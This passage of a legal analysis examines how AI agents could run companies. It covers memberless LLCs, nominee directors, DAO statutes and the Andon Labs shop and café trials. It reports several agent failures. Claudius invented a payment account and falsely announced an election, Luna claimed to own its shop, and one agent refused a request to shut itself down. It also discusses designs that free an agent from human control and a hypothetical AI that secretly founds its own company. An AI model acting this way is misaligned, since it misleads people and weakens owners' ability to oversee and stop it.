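Scherer also argues that courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd even if the wording of the statutes permits it. This is probably the most serious objection. Rules that let an LLC exist without members for a few months make sense as a way to keep the business running until somebody takes it over. A judge who reads statutes in light of their purpose could easily conclude that no legislature meant to let companies operate permanently without owners. The stakes might also make a judge cautious. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has written that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

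Bayern replies that courts decide particular disputes, usually after the company has been trading for some time. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. If a court declares the LLC dissolved, it has to decide what to do with the house. Returning it to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair. The neighbours probably have no right to sue, because nobody has wronged them.

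Bayern also thinks courts would struggle to say what is absurd about the arrangement. Memberless LLCs exist, and companies already let software accept orders and set pay. If an autonomous company commits fraud, courts can deal with the fraud, just as they do when people use ordinary LLCs to hide their ownership of property. One-person companies also once looked like an abuse of the law, and they are now routine. He sees legislatures moving in his direction and cites a Vermont statute that lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

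Other people would have better reasons to sue than the neighbours, who are an easy case for Bayern. Suppose Dana dies ten years after her withdrawal, when the LLC is worth $5 million. Her children could argue that she never validly withdrew, or that the LLC dissolved soon afterwards and its surplus belongs to her estate. A court could agree with them without reversing any of the LLC's past transactions. It would only have to choose between her family and a company that belongs to nobody. Dana's creditors could also challenge the original transfer if she gave away her assets while she owed them money.

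Legislative policy also looks less favourable to Bayern's argument than it did in 2019. Even under Delaware's proposed company form for AI managers, a company would dissolve if it had no member.

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless LLC controlled by software. Bayern's 2019 essay cites no such decision, and neither does Fagan's 2026 discussion of the technique. The statutes clearly allow an LLC to exist for some time without members, and the uniform act's text and comments support Bayern's view that the act's 90-day limit is optional. Nobody has tested in court whether a founder can remove the limit permanently, or whether the software's output would count as the LLC's decision once no member remains.

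### LLCs that keep members on paper

Bayern proposes fallback designs for founders who would rather not rely on a memberless company. In one, two LLCs own each other. Dana forms companies A and B and gives each an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to the agent. She then has each company admit the other as a member, and withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, so the 90-day period never begins.

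Corporate law discourages this kind of circular ownership. In Delaware, a corporation's shares carry no vote while they belong to the corporation itself or to another corporation in which it holds a majority of the votes. Bayern finds no equivalent rule in the typical LLC statute, and he points out that A and B would not need to vote, since their agreements already put the agent in charge. If Dana forms the two companies in different states, anyone who sues may also find it harder to obtain evidence from both.

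Cross-ownership, in which two LLCs are each other's only members, answers the argument that an LLC must have members by definition. It also gives each operating agreement an existing party, though that party is only the other LLC. It does little to satisfy a judge who thinks a human being should be somewhere in the chain of ownership, and a judge who would call a memberless LLC absurd would probably say the same of this arrangement.

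Another of Bayern's designs keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. For any new business decision or amendment to the operating agreement, 990 of them must take part and agree. To be safe, the founder pays 20 members to promise to vote against everything, although 11 would be enough to block any change. Until 990 members agree on a change, the LLC does whatever the agent determines.

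It may be more practical to keep a few members. Four people who support the project could remain as members, require unanimity to interfere with the agent, and promise by contract not to interfere or seek the LLC's dissolution. A sole member would give the agent little security, because that member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits. But the uniform act lets an agreement require an outsider's approval for amendments, which would make that member's power harder to use.

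Courts can sometimes dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do. A New York appellate court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. An LLC that the agent runs smoothly would not meet this test, even if its members had not agreed on anything for years.

Designs with human members are legally safer than the zero-member LLC, because courts are used to supermajority rules and passive investors. But these designs give the agent less independence. If all four of Dana's supporters change their minds, nobody is left to enforce their promises. Even 990 strangers might cooperate in voting to dissolve the LLC if it had $100 million for them to share.

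Bayern also mentions that a founder could break the law by forming a memberless LLC and giving the name of a false member. Operating agreements are private, so this would be difficult to detect.

### English, German and Swiss versions

Bayern and colleagues looked for similar openings in three European countries and found that company law there usually requires a human in some role, most often as a director. The table shows the law as they described it in 2017.

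| Entity | Members | Human beings required |
|---|---|---|
| German limited liability company (GmbH) | One to form it; it may later lose its last member, probably only for a time | All directors |
| Swiss stock corporation or limited liability company | At least one at all times | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | None | A board of trustees, normally at least three people |
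| UK company | At least one | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership (LLP) | Two, which may both be companies | None as members |

The German version requires a company to lose its last member, by accident or design. For example, a GmbH with a single owner could buy back all its own shares or inherit them when the owner dies. German scholars have argued about this "Kein-Mann-GmbH", or no-man company, since 1915. Some consider it impossible, and a few think it could last indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution.

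One of the main arguments against letting a company exist permanently without members is that nobody would make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them, which would weaken the argument considerably. But German law requires a GmbH's directors to be natural persons, so an AI agent operating through a GmbH with no human owner would still need a human director.

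Swiss law prevents memberless corporations more firmly. A Swiss company may not own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary. Its human directors may let software make management decisions, but courts might then hold them responsible as if they had made those decisions themselves. Shareholders could offer to cover a director's losses, which might persuade someone to take the job and do very little.

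A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It consists of assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose, and it may run a business. The purpose has to benefit someone, so a foundation that ran a public archive would be valid, but one that existed only to keep an AI agent running might not be. Human trustees would oversee the software and a government authority would permanently supervise the foundation, so the agent would have much less freedom than in Bayern's LLC.

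The United Kingdom's limited liability partnership (LLP) comes closest to the American LLC. Its members can be companies, and they can set its internal rules by private agreement. Two companies could therefore form an LLP and agree to treat an AI agent's decisions as the LLP's. The companies would still have to perform a few duties, such as approving the accounts.

In a bolder version, both members withdraw at the same time. UK law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members, but in this case no member remains to be held liable. The statute does not automatically close the LLP either.

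Bayern and colleagues do not expect this version to last. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP. With no members to approve its accounts, the LLP would fail to meet its filing obligations, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. They think the version with two corporate members is more likely to succeed. They knew of no litigation over either version.

### Orphan, Inc.

In Bayern's design, a human founder deliberately releases the software from human control. Fagan considers what would happen if an AI agent set up a company without permission. In his example, a corporation called Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, to search patent records for inventions that could link existing ones together, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds some valuable inventions that nobody has filed patents for, keeps them secret and creates its own company, Orphan, Inc., which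 uses them to sell medical diagnostic software.

Fagan thinks current law stops the example there, because an AI agent cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. An LLC or partnership without members might be possible, but he regards these as temporary and is uncertain whether they could lawfully last beyond 90 days. Elsewhere he writes that companies without human managers are "likely prohibited". His footnote on the 90-day rule is less pessimistic, and gives good reasons to think that an operating agreement can waive the rule. The difference may reflect doubt about how courts would apply a text that supports Bayern's position.

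To continue the example, Fagan assumes that the law has changed to allow companies with no legal persons as owners or managers. He argues that Parent should then own Orphan, Inc. He relies on accession, the property doctrine that gives the owner of one thing ownership of a new thing closely connected to it. The owner of a cow, for instance, owns her calf. Orphan AI did most of the later work, but it could do that work only because Parent had created it. Fagan also argues that companies would invest less in useful AI systems if they could lose the profits whenever a system started its own business.

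Parent might have to accept the liabilities along with the profits. Fagan suggests that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI did, even if Parent had programmed the system responsibly and could not have foreseen the new company.

His economic argument does not carry over easily to Bayern's zero-member LLC. Parent never agreed to give anything away, whereas Dana transferred her business to the LLC and left on purpose. Returning the profits to her would not encourage founders to invest in such companies, because the arrangement is designed for the founder to give up those profits.

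## AI agents as managers of companies that people own

Most people who want an AI agent to run a business also want to keep the profits, so they have no reason to withdraw from it as the founder does in Bayern's design. They can own an LLC in the ordinary way and let the agent manage it. This is legally much safer than a company with no members. People have already tried something close to it with shops in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

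### Whether a manager must be a person

An operating agreement cannot simply appoint an AI agent as manager, because Delaware's LLC Act requires a manager to be a "person". The best argument that software qualifies relies on the last words of the Act's definition, "any other individual or entity". An AI agent that has its own email address and spends its own budget somewhat resembles an entity.

But courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and everything listed here can already own property and go to court. The Act is also written on the assumption that a manager can be held responsible. Anyone who becomes a manager consents to being sued in Delaware for breaching duties to the company, and software cannot be sued.

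The uniform LLC act, which many other states follow, also defines a manager as a person. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Delaware's draft bill would let AI agents serve as legally recognised managers of a new type of company. This suggests that they cannot manage an LLC under current law.

Suppose Dana is the sole owner of a garden-tool company, and its operating agreement names her AI agent as manager. A court would probably give the appointment no effect, and management would fall to Dana as the only member. Little would change, because she could keep following the agent's advice.

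The mistake could matter more if Dana owned 60 percent of the company and Raj owned 40 percent. Raj might have invested because he expected that neither of them would be in charge, but under the default rule Dana would make the decisions. A court might avoid this result by reading the appointment as a promise by the members to do what the agent decides. They would do better to make that promise explicitly.

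### An operating agreement that binds the manager

The agreement can name Dana as manager and require her to carry out the agent's decisions. It might contain these terms:

- Dana must act on the agent's decisions about suppliers, prices and staff within two working days.
- "The agent" means a particular program on a particular account, and its first logged answer to a question is its decision.
- Dana may refuse a decision that is illegal, costs more than $20,000 or would leave the company unable to pay its debts.
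- If the agent stops working for a week, Dana decides alone until it works again.
- Dana and Raj must both consent before anyone amends the agreement, replaces the agent or changes its instructions.

The second term stops Dana from repeating a question until she gets an answer she likes, and the last stops her from rewriting the agent's instructions in her own favour. Without these terms, whoever configures the software would have most of the practical control.

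Suppose the agent decides to drop a supplier that belongs to Dana's brother, and Dana refuses to carry out the decision. Raj can sue her for breaking the agreement, and a court could order her to comply or to pay damages. As with a voting agreement between stockholders, the agent cannot object if Dana and Raj both want to keep the supplier.

If Dana were the sole owner, she would have no co-owner like Raj to hold her to the agreement. To protect the AI manager from interference, she could require an outsider's approval for amendments. The company that supplies the agent might be willing to take this role, but it would then have legal power over her business and could refuse to let her switch to a cheaper competitor.

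Dana also needs protection from liability if the agent makes a bad decision. As manager, she owes the company and Raj fiduciary duties by default, and following the agent's instructions is a poor defence if she knew the decision would do harm. The Act protects managers who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from employees or outside experts. An AI agent's report might count as a company record, but the agent is not an employee or expert under the Act. The agreement should therefore state that Dana is not liable for following the agent in good faith. It can also waive her fiduciary duties entirely.

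Another company can take Dana's place as manager. This adds a layer of limited liability, so if the managing company breaks the agreement, it may have no assets to pay Raj with. People are still involved, because somebody has to manage the managing company. Delaware courts can also hold the people who control the managing company to a duty of loyalty, under a line of cases that began with *In re USACafes* (1991).

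Dana would not have to sign much herself, since the agent can bind the LLC by placing orders electronically. She would still have to act when someone insists on dealing with a human, such as a landlord who wants to meet the tenant.

### Companies managed by code

A few legislatures have recognised management by software in laws intended for blockchain projects. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its money and voting rules in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. If a DAO has no recognised legal form, its members risk personal liability as partners in an ordinary partnership.

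Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO become an LLC. *Forming & Operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (Dilendorf and Tabba, 2021) explains that the founders could make the company "member-managed" or "algorithmically managed". An algorithmically managed company could form only if people could update its smart contracts. It also needed a registered agent in Wyoming to accept legal papers on its behalf, and it had to publish an identifier for the smart contracts that managed it.

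The Wyoming law gives code unusual authority. If the smart contract conflicts with the articles of organisation, the company's founding document, the smart contract prevails. The articles prevail over the operating agreement. In Dana's company, by contrast, the software has only the authority that the operating agreement gives it.

Wyoming requires an LLC run by code to have members. Dilendorf and Tabba note that the ordinary LLC rules fill gaps in the DAO law, including the rule that allows 90 days to replace the last member. A member can be a company, so no human has to be a member directly. In 2022, the legislature amended the DAO law to give management to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts, which makes it harder to argue that code can be the only manager.

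The 2018 Vermont law that Bayern cites is more cautious. A "blockchain-based LLC" remains subject to the state's ordinary LLC law, and its operating agreement must specify how people become members and how they vote on changes to the software. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022 that adopts Wyoming's original distinction between member-managed and algorithmically managed companies. It still requires a DAO to have members and to identify those with large voting stakes.

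None of these laws was written for AI agents, which differ from smart contracts. A smart contract applies fixed rules, and anyone can check on the blockchain what it did. An AI agent normally runs on ordinary servers and may give different answers to the same question. A founder could connect the two with a smart contract that makes any payment the agent approves with its private key. The smart contract would then technically manage the money, but the agent would decide which payments to make.

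A court might accept this, since the Wyoming law does not limit what a smart contract may respond to. But people must be able to update the contract, and whoever can update it can cut the agent off. The members would probably also keep some right to see the agent's records. According to Dilendorf and Tabba, a Wyoming DAO can refuse to give members information only if it is already available on an open blockchain, and an AI agent's reasoning would not be available there.

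### The proxy agency proposal

Germany, Switzerland and Britain require human directors, but some European countries, including Cyprus and Malta, let one company serve as another's director. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes using either country to set up a "proxy agency" made up of two limited companies. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which owns the assets and makes the contracts. A holding company owns the operating company, serves as its director, and can veto the AI system's decisions or shut the system down. A human controls the holding company.

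The operating company's articles would prohibit some activities, such as weapons development, and require quarterly public reports and annual outside audits. The company would keep half of its net profit, and the other half would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of AI systems. A serious breach, such as a human rights violation, would automatically suspend the AI system's autonomy. If the operating company had to close, the holding company would take over.

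Brensing describes this as limited legal personhood for AI, but the legal person is the operating company, as it would be in any corporate group. He mainly argues that an injured person would have one obvious company to sue. At present, that person may have to work out whether the developer, the operator or a data supplier was at fault.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, like Chesterman, worry that AI personhood would shield the people behind the system. Brensing answers that his holding company would bear ultimate liability, but limited liability ordinarily protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. A written guarantee from the holding company would be a better answer, if the holding company had enough money to honor it.

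The AI system would also have little protection from its owner. Brensing expects public reporting and the risk of legal costs to discourage arbitrary interference, but the person behind the holding company could still veto any decision. He reports that a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

### Shops and a café run by AI agents

The longest-running trials come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Its first trial was with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

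Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic also found that Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. After a customer persuaded it to abolish discount codes, it offered them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before quoting them largely eliminated loss-making weeks. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

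Several of the remaining failures would have caused legal trouble in an ordinary company. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 federal law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After one employee made unsupported claims about a vote, Claudius announced that another, Mihir, had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this. They had given Claudius no access to payment systems, so a person still checked every purchase.

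Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, gives its agent more freedom. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

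KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders considered this unlikely. The shop missed that target. After about four months, it had taken in roughly $25,000 from 800 products, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Computing for the AI alone had cost about $26,000, and just under $62,000 of the original budget remained.

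Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary retail errors, such as the surplus stock described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Others show how much the shop relied on its staff. Luna told the staff to sell everything without price tags and have customers phone to ask for prices. Schäfer reports that they ignored this instruction and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices. Luna had also failed to get a permit for the shop's awning and sign.

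The first dismissal took even more human involvement. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this request. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, which they could do because Andon Labs, not Luna, employs everyone at the shop.

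Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has nonetheless said that its agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). This fairly describes most daily decisions, but not the dismissal. Luna went further in an interview with Sherwood News, calling itself "the AI owner of Andon Market". Luna does not own any of the business, although it has practical control over much of it.

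Andon Labs has had similar results in Stockholm, where Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, has run a café since mid-April 2026. In less than a month, Mona spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the spending went on setting up the café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It did arrange the electricity and obtain a permit for outdoor seating, and Lichtenberg reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. By November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

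These results may be a poor guide to what the best agents could do now. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In August, Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models. But running a shop also requires remembering for months what one has ordered and promised, and Luna and Mona failed most clearly at this.

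The agents seem best suited to simple businesses. Petersson told Lichtenberg that, after a year of improvements, he did not think humans could run the office vending machine much better than the AI. Other owners may soon be able to try such agents. 유 (2026) reported in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스* that Andon Labs opened a waiting list in November for Pion, a platform for handing a business to AI agents.

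### Taking back control

An owner like Andon Labs can take back control of its business from the agent at any time. If Dana owns her LLC alone and has not given an outsider a veto, she can amend the operating agreement, cancel the agent's card and run the company herself. If she shares ownership with Raj under the agreement described above, she needs his consent, or a court's help if he refuses.

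An owner should not rely on the agent to cooperate. Lichtenberg reports that an Andon Labs agent refused when a journalist testing it asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The journalist did not own the business, so the agent may have been right to refuse. An owner can instead ask the bank and the company that hosts the software to cut off the agent's access, which they can do without its agreement. This is much easier if she has kept her own passwords and copies of the company's records.

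After Dana takes back control, the LLC must still perform the contracts the agent made for it. Dana also has to tell suppliers about the change, or apparent authority could bind the LLC to orders the agent places later.

The LLC Act does not require an owner to monitor the company. Delaware charges LLCs an annual tax and can cancel a company that fails to pay it for three years, but an AI agent can pay the tax from the company's account. Dana's company could therefore run for years without her involvement. The agent would have almost as much practical control as in a zero-member LLC, except that Dana could return at any time and her heirs could take over if she died.

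Suppose she stops reading the agent's reports, and it signs a five-year lease, at $4,000 a month, on a warehouse the company does not need. She notices 18 months later, after the company has paid $72,000. She can dismiss the agent immediately, but the LLC still owes the landlord $168,000, less whatever the landlord can recover by finding another tenant. Her savings are safe unless she guaranteed the lease. But if Raj is a member and the agreement did not waive her duties as manager, he could sue her for failing to watch the business.

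## Directing a corporate board through human directors and nominees

An AI agent has less scope to control a corporation than an LLC, because human directors run a corporation and are legally expected to use their own judgment. Directors can ask an agent for advice on every decision, but difficulties arise if they promise to follow the advice or stop checking it.

### Who may sit on a board

Delaware's rule that every director must be a natural person is typical of American law. The Model Business Corporation Act also requires a board of "individuals", which excludes companies as well as software. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson would relax this rule. Bainbridge argues in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2017) that the rule prevents corporations from hiring "board service providers", companies that would serve as the entire board. Such a company would be a legal person,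 so it could hold the seats and leave the decisions to an AI agent.

The United Kingdom is more permissive. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one director to be a natural person, but any legal person can fill the other seats, according to the official notes to the Act. In a British company with one human director and two corporate ones, an AI agent could therefore outvote the human if the people running the corporate directors followed its advice.

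Parliament has passed a stricter rule, section 156A of the Act, which would require every director to be a natural person. The government had not yet brought it into force when the law firm Gateley wrote *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* in about 2024.

A Delaware board can consist of one person. If there are more directors, the Delaware Code lets the charter give some of them more votes than others. With five directors, the charter could give one director five votes and the other four one each. If that director always followed an AI agent's advice, the agent would decide every question that needed a simple majority.

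### How far directors may rely on an AI agent

Many boards already use AI. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, cites a 2025 survey of 638 American directors in which 35 percent said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. He also notes that Lloyds Banking Group has introduced an AI tool that helps its executives prepare for board meetings. Uses like these raise few legal problems as long as the directors still make the decisions.

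Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. But the expert must be a "person", so an AI agent does not qualify.

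An article on the legal site Mondaq concludes that directors should rely on the people who use and check the AI rather than its output. If a finance director tests an agent's sales forecast and presents it to the board, the other directors can rely on the finance director. If the agent emails them the forecast directly, their best argument for relying on it is that it has become a company record. California's statute also lists the people on whom directors may rely, which led a writer on JD Supra to ask whether it covers AI reports.

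Australian law raises the same problem. Bell points out that it lets directors delegate their powers to a "person", which does not include an AI system. He leaves open what happens when a director delegates a task to an employee who then hands it to AI. He suggests that managers should tell the board when they have used AI to prepare a report and how they checked the results.

Directors without the protection of section 141(e) are not automatically liable, because courts still defer to business decisions that directors make carefully and in good faith. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied that deference to the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, and found them grossly negligent. They had approved the company's sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive without asking how he arrived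 at the price. A board that accepted an AI agent's valuation without asking how the agent reached it would be in much the same position.

Delaware responded to the case by letting charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Directors who trust an agent too readily may therefore pay nothing, while those who knowingly stop doing their job and approve whatever the agent proposes have much less protection. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to boards only where AI supports human judgment instead of replacing it.

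### Delegation and abdication

A board may delegate work but may not give up its responsibility for the company. The leading case is *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). A group of stockholders in an oil company had agreed that the directors they chose would vote as the group's representatives decided. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that an agreement is invalid if it removes from directors "in a very substantial way their duty to use their own best judgment".

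The rule lets a board delegate broadly. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a stockholder challenged a contract that entitled the chief executive to a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court did not consider the contract an abdication, because a board can decide to give an executive wide authority and accept the cost of changing its mind.

A board could probably let an AI agent set prices, order stock and draft the budget, provided that the board limited the agent's authority and could withdraw it. A resolution to adopt all of the agent's future recommendations on mergers and dividends would be hard to defend. *Abercrombie* mainly limits a board's ability to give up its power to refuse, so a board that reads each recommendation and agrees with all of them has not broken the rule, even though the agent may have a great deal of practical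 control.

Directors, like stockholders, can also sign a written consent that takes effect when a specified event happens within the next 60 days, though every director has to sign. They could agree, for example, that the company will buy back shares if an AI agent reports that the price has fallen below $10. Any director can revoke the consent before it takes effect.

### The duty of oversight

Directors who delegate daily business still have to supervise it. The standard comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid around $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems that give them timely and accurate information, as *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* explains. They can also be liable for ignoring warning signs from those systems.

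These claims rarely succeed, because the plaintiff has to show bad faith. One claim survived a motion to dismiss in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) applies *Caremark* to AI and argues that directors need not understand how a machine-learning model works internally, but must make a good-faith effort to test and supervise the systems they rely on. Supervision is harder if the agent that runs the business also writes the board's reports, because an agent that misunderstands a safety rule may break it and then report that the company is complying. A careful board would want some information from a source the agent does not control, such as an outside auditor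 or a customer-complaints line that goes to a person.

### Nominee directors

A nominee director holds a board seat at someone else's request and is expected to look after that person's interests. Under Delaware law, however, nominees owe the same duties to the company and all its stockholders as any other director.

The standard example is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's information to calculate that Signal would do well at any price up to $24 a share. They did not share this calculation with UOP's independent directors, who approved a sale at $21. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the two men owed UOP their full loyalty, even though they worked for Signal.

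Suppose Dana turns her garden-tool company into a Delaware corporation. She keeps 60 percent of the shares, and Raj has the other 40 percent. Dana elects her friend Mei as the only director, and Mei promises in writing to do whatever the AI agent recommends. The agent recommends selling the company's warehouse for $300,000, but Mei knows a dealer who would pay $400,000.

If Mei approves the sale, Raj can sue her on the company's behalf, and her promise to follow the agent is no defence. If she refuses, Dana probably cannot enforce the promise, because it took away Mei's freedom to use her own judgment in much the way *Abercrombie* forbids. But Dana can use her majority to remove Mei the same day and elect somebody more obedient, which gives her more control than the promise does.

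Dana might also ask Mei for a resignation letter that takes effect if the agent reports that she has ignored its advice. The Delaware Code allows a resignation to depend on a future event, but it expressly allows an irrevocable one only when that event is the director's failure to win a specified share of the vote for re-election. Mei could therefore probably withdraw hers.

Section 173 of the British Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Directors do not breach this duty by acting as the company's constitution authorises, or by following an agreement the company has made that restricts their discretion. A company could try to use these exceptions to require its directors to follow an AI agent. The directors would still have to take reasonable care and promote the company's success, so they could not safely carry out a recommendation they knew to be foolish. Australia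 has no equivalent of section 173, but Bell notes that a director there can breach a duty by "improperly acting blindly at the direction of another person".

### Nominee shareholders

A nominee shareholder has much more freedom than a director to follow instructions. Shareholders may generally vote in their own interests and for any reason, so a promise to vote as an AI agent recommends does not conflict with a duty to the company. The main exception is a controlling shareholder, who owes duties to the company and the other investors.

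If Mei holds 1,000 shares as Dana's nominee and votes against the agent's advice, the company will normally count the vote, because Mei is the stockholder on its ledger. Dana can then sue Mei for breaking their agreement. She may also be able to get a court order before the vote if she learns of Mei's plans in time.

If Mei holds the shares for the agent alone, with no person or company behind it, nobody could sue her for selling them and keeping the money. A trust would be somewhat safer, because Delaware allows some trusts that serve a purpose instead of a beneficiary. But the trustee must be a legal person, and somebody else has to be willing to enforce the trust. Banks and company registries may also want to know whom a nominee represents.

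### Shadow directors

British law can impose directors' duties on people who control a board without sitting on it. The *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are accustomed to following. HMRC, the British tax authority, says in its *National Minimum Wage Manual* that shadow directors can be individuals or companies.

An AI agent cannot be a shadow director, because it is not a person. Bell reaches this conclusion about Australia's similar rule, though he finds it a little awkward, because the rule is meant to cover anyone with real influence over a company, apart from professional advisers, and an AI system might have more influence than anybody else. But he also asks how a court could hold a system without legal personality to account.

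The people behind the agent are more likely than the agent itself to qualify as shadow directors. Suppose Dana's company is British and its three directors have followed the AI agent's recommendations for two years. Dana is not a director, but she sets the agent's goals and has told the board to do as it says. A court could well treat her as a shadow director because she instructs the board through the agent.

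The firm that developed the agent is probably not a shadow director if it sells the same software to thousands of businesses and knows nothing about Dana's. It would be more likely to count as one if its staff adjusted the agent's advice for her company. Witney observes that it is quite hard to become a shadow director, because the directors must habitually act on the outsider's instructions and not merely seek advice. The Act also excludes anyone whose advice the directors follow only because it is given in a professional capacity, which could protect a consultant who sets up the agent.

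A parent company does not take on the general duties of a shadow director merely because its subsidiary's board usually follows its instructions. Dana could try to use this partial exemption by putting a holding company between herself and the business, but it covers only companies, so it would not protect her personally if the directors were really following her instructions.

If the directors chose the agent and nobody outside the board steers it, there may be no shadow director. An injured creditor or shareholder would then have to seek a remedy from the directors.

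### Stockholder agreements that bind the board

In Delaware, a corporation can promise a stockholder not to make certain decisions without approval. Such a contract could give an AI agent's recommendations more force than any director's promise could.

The validity of these contracts was uncertain until recently. The investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed that its board would get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget and appointing senior officers. In February 2024, the Court of Chancery held that these requirements were void because they left the board unable to manage the company.

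The legislature responded later that year by adding section 122(18) to Delaware's corporation statute. The section allows a corporation to agree with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, to seek the approval of specified "persons or bodies" before acting, or to ensure that its directors do certain things. Such a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it conflicts with the charter or that its terms would be illegal in the charter.

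The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* case continued. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The court reasoned that the company could have put the same restrictions in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable, meaning it stood unless someone challenged it successfully. The stockholder had waited nine years to sue, which was too long. The court did not decide whether the restrictions would have survived a prompt challenge.

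An agreement of this kind can outlast the majority ownership that produced it. The founders of Goosehead Insurance and their fellow investors could nominate most of the board and veto mergers, large share issues and the choice of senior officers, as long as they owned 10 percent of the shares. In September 2022, after they had sold their majority, the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the share price fell more than 21 percent in a day. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, approved a settlement that removed some of the vetoes and let the board override the others when its fiduciary duties required it.

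Under section 122(18), Dana's corporation could promise her, as a stockholder, not to borrow more than $50,000 or replace its officers unless her AI agent approves. The agent is not a person, and calling it a "body" would be a stretch. It would be safer to describe its output as a condition, so that the company may not borrow unless a particular program has produced a favourable report. If the board borrowed anyway, Dana could sue the company for damages or ask a court to stop the loan.

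This would give the agent's decisions legal effect against the whole corporation, including Raj. But only Dana could enforce the contract, and she and the board could cancel it without consulting the agent. The directors would also keep their fiduciary duties, so they could be sued for agreeing to an absurd contract.

It is less clear whether the corporation could promise to do everything the agent recommends. Raj could argue that such a promise evades the rule that directors must be human, and would be illegal if it were in the charter. No court appears to have decided this question. A short list of vetoes would be much easier to defend.

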